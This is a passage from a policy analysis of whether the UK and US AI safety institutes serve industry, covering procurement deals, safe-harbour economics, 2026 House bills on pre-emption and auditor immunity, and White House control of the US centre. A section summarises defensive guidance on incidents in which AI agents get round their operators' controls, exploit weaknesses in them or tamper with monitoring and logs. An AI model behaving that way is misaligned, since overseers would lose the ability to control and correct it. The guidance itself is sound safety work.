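The British government has linked the institute to economic growth in less combative terms. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the institute's new name in February 2025, it promised that a revitalised institute would boost public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". Because the aim was to raise confidence in AI generally, any company selling it in Britain stood to gain, including American ones.

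The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, under which the two sides would share ideas on how AI could improve public services and use it to look for scientific breakthroughs. Ministers hoped that similar agreements with other leading companies would raise productivity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies, and that his company would continue to work closely with the institute on evaluations. He thus presented Anthropic both as a possible supplier to the government and as a company whose models the government tests.

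The department credited the agreement to its Sovereign AI unit, not to the institute. The announcement mentioned no contract, investment or price, and it did not make Anthropic's access to public services depend on a test result. It shows that ministers promoted testing and growth together, but it is poor evidence that either affected the other.

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the government in July 2025, and Google DeepMind agreed a partnership that December. Both agreements combined economic or scientific aims with closer research ties to the institute. By January 2026 the department that housed the institute was also a customer of Anthropic, one of the companies the institute tested. That month it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant would start by advising people looking for work.

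This creates a conflict of interest even if nobody mentions the contract to the testers. A minister who has just put Claude on a government website would be embarrassed by a report that it was easy to manipulate. A company that hopes for more public work also has a reason to give testers generous early access, which may help explain why the voluntary system has worked as well as it has. Still, the institute published its damaging findings on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 despite the agreements.

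A critic who wanted to connect the GOV.UK work with the institute would need to find a tender that gave Anthropic credit for cooperating with the institute, or officials who discussed access and contracts in the same negotiation. Parliament could ask for the tender documents. A simple precaution would be to let officials who buy AI see the institute's full results for every bidder, while keeping the testers out of the negotiations. The government would then use its expertise to buy carefully, and a company with poor safeguards could lose money as a result.

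### A plan to build a testing industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help a different industry, the British firms that test AI systems for others, known as AI assurance. They cite government estimates that AI assurance supports 12,500 jobs in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that it could be worth almost £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. One forecast puts the global market as high as $276 billion. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion, since the British one implies nearly twentyfold growth in a few years and depends on governments and customers demanding many tests.

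Under their plan, the institute would keep improving Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which other national institutes already use. New firms could start testing without building their own tools. The institute would help write the requirements for government contracts, particularly for critical infrastructure, where ministers may want a British firm to do the checking. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, a separate body, would certify the firms that met those requirements. The government has already set aside £11 million for new assurance technology.

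Part of this is a sensible public service. Free tools help every tester, and a hospital or power company needs someone competent to check AI products the institute has no time to examine. Public purchasing would also cover uses of AI that the institute's tests of frontier models leave out.

But the institute would then have an industry of its own to look after. If it wrote requirements around Inspect, firms whose staff already knew the software would have an advantage, and some of those staff would probably be former employees of the institute. It might also hesitate to say that a kind of test was worthless if British firms made money from it. Unlike AI developers, assurance firms earn more when the law requires more testing.

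Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the role goes beyond the institute's remit and would need a political decision. Their plan rightly keeps certification with the accreditation service, so that the people who write the tests do not also decide who gets on the list. The institute would still be promoting an industry, but ministers would have decided this openly, and companies that build AI would gain only indirectly.

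### From a finding to public money

An American report published on 20 November 2026 comes close to showing how an institute's finding can support a subsidy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months studying why American firms use Chinese AI models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance.

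In their foreword, the two chairmen cited NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The recommendations begin under the heading "Build the American Alternative". According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they include a national initiative that would give developers of American open-weight models public computing power, shared facilities for evaluation and lawful access to frontier models for training. Giving these developers public computing power would in effect subsidize them.

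Besides NIST's finding, the committees relied on company documents, classified briefings, a joint warning from three security agencies and an American developer's report on the Zhipu model. Their case for public computing rests mainly on price, which NIST's finding did not address. A committee recommendation also does not provide any money by itself.

An initiative for open models would benefit smaller developers and firms that rent out computing more than the companies that the US centre usually tests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly closed models, so the initiative would fund their competitors, and the two companies might have to let those competitors learn from their systems.

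The committees' purchasing proposals would help American developers more widely. The government had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, in an order made public in October. The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts. They would also stop organisations from buying such models with federal cybersecurity grants, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports. A contractor that uses a cheap Chinese model would have to replace it, probably with an American one. The taxpayer might pay the difference through higher contract prices, without any subsidy appearing in the budget.

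A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The US centre would be an obvious source of those warnings. If it supplied them for a law meant to win customers for American models, it would be harder for the centre to claim that it only measured models.

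It is unclear whether the October order relied on the centre's tests of DeepSeek. If the order cited them as a reason, it would clearly link an evaluation to public purchasing. A grant decision or tax law that named an institute's result would show a similar link for subsidies, if records showed that the result had changed the decision. In Britain, the evidence could be a contract that a company won partly because the institute had tested its model. A minister quoting a test in a speech after deciding to spend the money would not show a link, since politicians often look for supporting evidence after they decide.

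Even a clear link would not prove capture, because the finding might be correct and the decision sensible. An agency that stopped buying DeepSeek because tests showed how easily attackers could hijack it would be using the centre's work well, even if the contract then went to OpenAI. It would be suspicious if the centre had found the same weakness in an American model and the agency never heard about it.

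## Whether the institutes help companies to escape liability and state law

Critics of the institutes fear a bargain in which companies get protection from lawsuits or state laws in return for submitting to federal testing or hiring an auditor approved by a federal body. Such protection could be worth money to a company even without any public spending. It could take the form of pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state laws, or a safe harbour, which shields a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions.

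Congress had not enacted this bargain by December 2026, but companies have asked for parts of it, and several bills would grant some of what they asked for.

### What a safe harbour does to a company's incentives

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. If the courts would make the company pay for all of it, its expected liability is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million. A $30 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce that liability by $50 million, so the company should take it even if it cares only about money.

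If a safe harbour waives 80 per cent of the liability, the company expects to pay $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The precaution costs $30 million and would save the company only $10 million, so it no longer takes it. The expected harm is still $100 million, but the victims bear most of it.

| Share of liability waived | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving | Worth $30 million? |
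|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| 40% | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | Break-even |
| 80% | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |

If w is the share waived, the saving is (1 − w) × $50 million, which exceeds $30 million only when w is below 40 per cent. A fairly modest waiver can therefore change the decision.

The result is different if the company gets the waiver only by taking the precaution. It then faces the full $100 million in liability if it skips the precaution, but expects to pay only $40 million if it takes it ($30 million for the precaution and $10 million in liability). A well-designed safe harbour can give a company a stronger reason to be careful than full liability does.

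The company has too little reason to take precautions that are not on the list. Suppose it later discovers a second precaution, which costs $6 million and would halve the remaining risk. This would prevent $25 million of expected harm, but the company would save only a fifth of that, or $5 million, so it would not take it. Whoever writes the conditions therefore has to think of every worthwhile precaution and keep the list up to date, which is hard when the models change every few months.

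### Why a clear standard might do better than the courts

The example assumes that victims can sue successfully, but they may not be able to. A hospital that loses its network in a cyberattack would have to find out which model the attacker used, show that the developer had been careless, and persuade a court to hold the developer liable for a crime somebody else committed. If victims recovered their losses in only one case out of five, the company's expected liability would be $20 million, and it would skip the $30 million precaution even without a safe harbour.

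A company can also be too small to pay for all the harm it causes. If it has $2 billion and causes $10 billion of harm, it goes bankrupt and the victims get no compensation for the rest. Its expected liability is then at most 1 per cent of $2 billion, which is again $20 million.

In both cases, a clear standard could make the company more careful than the courts would, because officials can enforce it before anybody gets hurt. If the fine were $1 million a day, then after 30 days a company that skipped a required $30 million precaution would owe as much as the precaution cost. This works only if officials find out about the violation, so they need competent testers or auditors.

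But this argument only supports having a standard, which a government can set without waiving liability. Under American car-safety law, for example, a manufacturer that meets the federal standard can generally still be sued over a dangerous design. The better argument for a waiver is that companies may want something in exchange for joining a voluntary scheme.

One defence of pre-emption is that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the main House proposal, said that America should not regulate itself into falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The argument depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws, since a single rule could be stricter than most of them or weaker than all of them.

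### What the companies asked for

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking Congress to establish the US institute in law. The institute then existed only by executive decision, so a new president could have closed it. The signatories described it as a source of research and voluntary standards. Asking for a permanent institute differs from asking for protection from lawsuits, so the letter is poor evidence that companies supported the institute in exchange for such protection.

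OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 is much better evidence. Officials had asked for ideas for the President's AI Action Plan, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies. It suggested that the Commerce Department could run the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned US institute, as a single point of contact with the government. OpenAI was fairly open that companies would get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models in exchange for taking part.

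Less than three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the renamed centre industry's main point of contact in the government. This resembles the front door OpenAI had asked for, though a standards agency might have taken on that role anyway. OpenAI had also wanted relief from state laws, but Lutnick's announcement did not free any company from them.

The administration also tried to pre-empt state AI laws without involving the centre's tests. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the technology industry welcomed the order, Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it, and the effort had stalled in the courts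 by June 2026. Pre-emption of this kind would be worse for the public than the bargain critics fear, because it would free companies from state rules without adding any federal check in return.

By 2026 the leading companies had taken more varied positions. OpenAI supported a bigger budget for the centre, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for compulsory testing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. A company could support all of these measures because it wants effective oversight, or because it expects them to come with pre-emption of state law.

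Most of the lobbying is not on the public record. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them.

Some of the institute's supporters reject the bargain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, helped organise the 2024 letter. In June 2026 its president, Brad Carson, called pre-empting the states "a generational mistake", MeriTalk reported.

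### The June 2026 draft: what it offers developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed version of the bargain on 4 June 2026. Their discussion draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), often shortened to GAAIA. It would establish the US centre in law, though only for three years, and give it far more to do than it has now.

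The main duties would fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire a private auditor twice a year to check. The draft calls these auditors independent verification organisations. The centre's director would license them, write rules on their conflicts of interest, read their reports and refer violations to the Attorney General. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

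In exchange, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate how people use AI, apply general laws such as those on consumer protection, and enforce the federal duties in court if their attorneys general opted in. Trahan's office gave two examples of California laws the ban would cover. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of the other deal with watermarks on AI-made content, according to Saxena.

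The draft would still let people sue developers, for example for negligence if a model harmed them, because it expressly preserves remedies under the states' common law, which judges make through their decisions. A developer would probably show the court a favourable audit as evidence of care, but the draft would not make the audit decisive.

The pre-emption also doesn't depend on the tests. A company would be free of the state laws even if its auditor found serious faults, and so would a developer too small to need an auditor. OpenAI's 2025 proposal at least limited the relief to companies that took part, whereas the draft would give it to the whole industry.

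The timing also favours the companies. Pre-emption would start as soon as the law took effect, but developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire their first auditors. The duties and the pre-emption would both expire three years after enactment. A large developer could therefore get 36 months of relief from state law while being audited for only about 24, although it would have to publish a report with each new model from the start.

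The auditors' standard is also looser than it sounds, because they would ask only whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the invented example, a model with $100 million of expected harm and $5 billion of expected benefits would pass without the $30 million precaution, even though the precaution would prevent more than $30 million of harm. A better test would be whether the developer had taken every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. The centre could try to require this in its rules, but the draft's definition would give developers a good argument against it.

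### Who would get immunity from lawsuits

The draft's real liability shield is for auditors, who would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, provided they held a licence at the time. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in certain ways, such as by helping somebody make a biological weapon.

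The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than most civil cases require. An auditor that had followed the centre's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor even if the auditor had lied, because the exception would not cover property.

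Obernolte and Trahan borrowed the definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. One passage in their draft still refers to the "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the victim, which makes no sense for an AI audit. The vaccine law also set up a fund to compensate people with serious injuries, but the draft's audit provisions have no such fund, so victims would have to rely on suing the developer.

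Full liability could leave only a few huge accounting firms, or nobody, bidding to do the audits. An auditor that charges $5 million could never pay a share of $10 billion in damages, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. But total immunity goes much further than this problem requires. Congress could, for instance, cap an auditor's liability at several times its fee, so it would still have something to lose if it did careless work.

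Under the draft, the developer would choose and pay its auditor, and the auditor's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence. The centre would have to revoke that licence if models the auditor had approved turned out not to control catastrophic risk well enough. The centre would therefore do part of the work that courts usually do, and it would need enough staff and independence to close down an auditor that the leading companies liked. It would also have the job of speeding up the adoption of AI, which fits awkwardly with the power to revoke auditors' licences.

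### A quieter kind of protection

Companies would also gain from the rules on information. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had given it voluntarily, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's activity. The purpose is sensible, since developers may stop sharing information if they fear being punished for it. But if a company told the centre about a dangerous ability in its newest model, a state regulator might have to discover that ability independently before acting on it.

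A company's lawyers could also argue that the limit covers audit findings, because it applies to information that the centre receives while carrying out its duties, and one of those duties is to collect audit reports. The sponsors presumably meant it to cover only voluntary disclosures, since the draft elsewhere directs the centre to pass violations on for enforcement. A sentence excluding audit findings from the limit would remove the ambiguity.

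### How the July bill changed the bargain

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved its share of them over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena. The part on catastrophic risk became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

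The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license auditors, instead of the US centre. The same department would still be in charge, but the testers would no longer supervise private firms as well. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no immunity for auditors. The office's summary of the June draft had mentioned immunity explicitly, so the sponsors may have dropped the idea.

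The pre-emption is narrower than in June. States could not add duties for developers on independent audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's rule on training data would probably survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The new federal duties would come in tiers:

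| Developer | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the same period | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a risk plan and hire a yearly compliance auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed body to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

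A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million of AI spending over three years could be a large developer under the June draft but not under the July bill. Under the bill, it would not need a risk plan or an auditor, and states could not require them either. The Under Secretary could raise the spending thresholds but not lower them, so more companies could become exempt.

The FRONTIER Act would require more of the companies in other ways. They would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed in the June draft. The Commerce Secretary could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

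The institutes have never had this power, which makes the bill difficult to dismiss as a gift to the industry. The bill would also give companies some protection. The Secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and a court could then review the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. To repeat its June order against Anthropic on those grounds, the government would have to use this procedure.

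### Making the centre permanent without the bargain

In April, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a simpler bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law for six years as a research and testing body. It would not give the centre new enforcement authority or require companies to share data with it. The bill's table of contents lists no provisions on pre-emption of state law or liability relief for developers.

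Lieu's bill, like the June draft, bars the use of shared information to regulate the company that supplied it. This would help developers a little, but they would still have to obey every state law and could still face lawsuits. The bill shows that Congress could grant the industry's 2024 request for a permanent institute without giving companies either of the protections that critics worry about. A public-interest critic might still call the institute a testing body with no enforcement powers.

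### California's private auditors

The clearest example of a safe harbour was a California bill, SB 813, which involved no government institute. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained legal protection against claims for personal injury and property damage.

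This was close to the conditional waiver in the invented example, so its value depended on how strict the certifiers were. A certificate that waived 80 per cent of a $100 million expected liability would be worth $80 million to the developer, giving it a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a bad certifier, but perhaps only after an accident.

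SB 813 became California's auditor law in September 2026. A state can require or encourage audits without protecting developers from lawsuits, so the two ideas should be judged separately. Protection from lawsuits is worthwhile only if it leads companies to take precautions they would otherwise skip.

The FRONTIER Act might not displace such a law. It would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, but a voluntary scheme imposes no duty. If California later made audits of catastrophic risk compulsory, the federal bill would probably block that requirement.

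The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Role of the US centre | Effect on state law | Liability relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIA, June 2026 draft | Licenses and disciplines private auditors | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Near-total for auditors; none for developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None in licensing, which goes to a new Under Secretary | Blocks state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | None in the sponsors' summary |
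| American Leadership in AI Act, April 2026 | Voluntary research and testing | None listed | None listed for developers |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | None; the state approves private certifiers | None, as it is a state law | Protection in court for certified developers |

None of these would let a developer escape a lawsuit on the grounds that a government institute had tested its model. The charge that the institutes already help companies to avoid liability is therefore wrong, at least for the United States. The charge that companies want to exchange cooperation for relief from state law is much better supported, and the June draft would have made the centre a key part of that exchange. Capture would still be hard to prove under Wei and colleagues' test. OpenAI's submission shows that at least one company asked for something similar, but Obernolte and Trahan had other reasons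 for their proposal and added duties that OpenAI had not requested.

### What is law and what the midterms change

The laws in force or due to take effect are all state laws. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and California also has a law on auditors. New York's frontier safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal proposals had not become law by the beginning of December 2026.

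Both parts of the bargain, requirements on companies and federal pre-emption of state law, had opponents even before the elections. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, opposed pre-emption. So did the conservative Republican Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

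In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan then began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would pre-empt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one and add audits of recursive self-improvement.

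Letting states keep stricter rules would remove most of what companies hoped to gain. A state that gave developers 15 days to report an incident would have to accept the federal limit of 72 hours, but a state that required a report within 24 hours could keep its rule. Developers would have to meet the federal standard and any stricter state standards. It may also be hard to decide which law is stricter, for instance when a state allows more time but covers more kinds of incident, and companies would probably ask the courts to settle such disputes.

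The Democrats still need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes. A new law will therefore need Republican support and probably the president's consent, and some form of pre-emption is the obvious thing for the Democrats to offer in return.

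Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Republicans who want broad pre-emption have a good reason to settle before then, while Democrats can expect better terms if they wait.

The results in the states may matter more. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, where the new attorneys general could opt in to enforcing a federal law if Congress passed one. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress. Each new state law would give companies more to comply with, and so make a federal bargain more valuable to them.

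## Whether the institutes are independent of the government of the day

Neither the British nor the American institute has legal independence from its government. A company that wants gentler tests can bypass the testers and appeal to the president or minister in charge, who may be able to replace the director, reassign the staff or keep a report private. A government can also silence an institute for its own reasons, such as hiding a weakness from an enemy or avoiding an embarrassing headline, and companies may benefit even if they didn't ask for it.

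### Companies with the president's ear

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and built a close relationship with the president.

Something similar may have happened to the testing framework of June 2026. Trump planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) writes that the change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, and other technology industry leaders. The callers apparently reached the president without going through the US centre. But Mitchell does not say what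 they asked for, and Trump may have had objections of his own.

An administration can also ignore an honest test result. Before Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline that June, the centre seems to have tested the technology, and its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. The results appear to have had little effect on the export order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among senior officials, Sacks and several business leaders.

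### How the US centre lost its directors and its public voice

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. It acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Financial Express article *Who is Chris Fall?*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so it was probably not objecting to hiring from AI companies in general. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July.

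Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was a former head of the Energy Department's science office. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his NIST job.

Over the same months, the administration also limited what the centre could publish. In May the Commerce Department took down the announcement of the centre's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new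 order, though the centre continued testing in private.

Despite the halt, the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July. This exception suited the administration, which wanted the public to know about the weaknesses of Chinese models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's public reports had stopped.

The evidence mostly points to a contest inside the government rather than to the companies. The Journal's sources said that Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security officials to have more say over testing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power. Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models. That is closer to what critics would expect from the industry's allies, but the Journal did not report that he had asked for the centre's silence.

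### The Associated Press findings

The Associated Press brought the centre's problems to wider attention on 8 November 2026. Its main new finding was that White House officials, or others acting for them, had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to an office of the White House. AP's sources were two former government officials who knew about the talks and spoke anonymously to protect the centre's current staff. AP also reported that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

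The arrangement is informal. The centre remains part of the Commerce Department, so Congress has no new order or law to examine, and outsiders cannot see what instructions the White House gives it.

The critics AP describes feared that findings might be altered or muted and that politics might influence decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons. The investigation gives no example of an altered finding. Two informed sources are reasonable evidence that the reporting arrangement exists, but they do not show how the White House has used it.

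The White House did not answer AP's specific questions. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". The statement did not confirm or deny the reporting arrangement or explain why the centre had stopped publishing.

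Some people thought closer contact with the White House could help the centre, perhaps by bringing it more money. This is plausible, since its tests seem to have mattered little in June. But if the centre advises the president only in private, it could gain influence without becoming more useful to the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, and that this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

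### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Under the June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the government's review of new models instead of the centre, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the director of the NSA decides which models the review may include, even though the Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme.

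The agencies use a classified process to measure a model's cyber abilities and set the threshold for review. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that this could let the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public. If a well-connected company persuaded officials to leave its model out, nobody outside would know. The same secrecy could let officials be harsher on a company they disliked.

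The hacking tasks need to stay secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure, such as who takes part and how a company can challenge a decision. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified letter explaining its policy, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

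The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in the autumn.

### What the centre still published

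The centre still published some guidance. On 16 October it released ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The practices concern agents that get round their operators' controls by taking significant actions nobody told them to take. According to National Law Review, the agencies do not count an outsider tricking an agent into misbehaving as the main cause of such an incident.

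Some of the advice is demanding. Companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and should keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs. Before restarting after an incident, they should check that their repairs would have stopped it. They should also preserve the model's weights and reasoning records where investigators need them. After meeting their legal reporting duties, companies may send details of incidents and near misses to the centre and the NSA.

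ExecutiveGov reports that the centre drew on its experience testing frontier models and their safeguards, and that members of a NIST consortium commented on the document. The work was timely because several of the 2026 incidents had happened during companies' own tests. The document shows that the centre could still do useful technical work with the security agencies and put its name on the result.

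But guidance cannot replace published assessments, because it does not show the public whether any company follows it. Even a captured or intimidated institute could publish guidance without much risk. National Law Review expects the recommended practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so they could still count against a careless developer in court.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

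On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that the companies promised:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems;
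- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the auditor and the internal team.

The law firm's account mentions no role for the centre. The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", although helping industry to write voluntary standards is one of the centre's official tasks. Holding those meetings at NIST would at least mean that a public official was present. It might also ease Crowell & Moring's antitrust worries about competitors meeting to agree on standards.

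Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing plays if companies are to rely on internal teams and outside evaluators. The centre could check the auditors' work, much as it would have done under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, but the published accounts of the accord do not mention such a role.

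Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, so the report is due in early 2027.

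The partial list of members in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* includes the vice-president, the defence secretary and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, but nobody from the centre or the Commerce Department. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sacks are outside participants. Sacks is an investor with a record of warning against slow testing, and he will now have a say in the government's plans for AI.

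However, the reported charter doesn't read like an industry wish list. Under it, the Force is to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. It is also to consider the consequences of excessive regulation. The Force could recommend a larger role for the centre, and some of the centre's former officials now work at the White House, where they could argue for one. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the initiative for having no durable strategy backed by Congress.

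### Britain's institute is close to its prime minister too

The UK institute also works closely with the prime minister. Jade Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while she was the institute's chief technology officer. Transformer cites such links as one reason the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Burnham has since given it a part in his diplomacy, promising that it will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

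Closeness to a leader therefore does not by itself explain why the American centre went quiet. The British institute kept publishing, and some of its work appears in the companies' documents. According to Transformer, OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by American ones. The American testers may have found fewer, or the companies may not have been free to name them.

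The November letter on self-improving AI is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the institute published it at Burnham's request. He could presumably have kept it private. The alarming letter from his own experts also supported two of his plans, which 10 Downing Street announced on the same occasion. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency.

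A better test of the institute's independence would be whether it would publish a finding that embarrassed ministers, for example that the Claude assistant they had chosen for GOV.UK was easy to manipulate. The institute reported on its own failure in the Mythos 5 incident, which is a good sign. But as a directorate of a ministry, it has no legal right to publish over a minister's objection.

### What would make an institute more independent

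The table lists four possible protections, what each might have changed in the United States in 2026, and how each would reduce speed and access to secret information.

| Protection | Likely effect in 2026 | Cost in speed | Cost in access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | A firmer claim to its tasks when security agencies took over the review | New tasks may need a new law | Small if the institute stays in its department, larger if it moves away from its partners |
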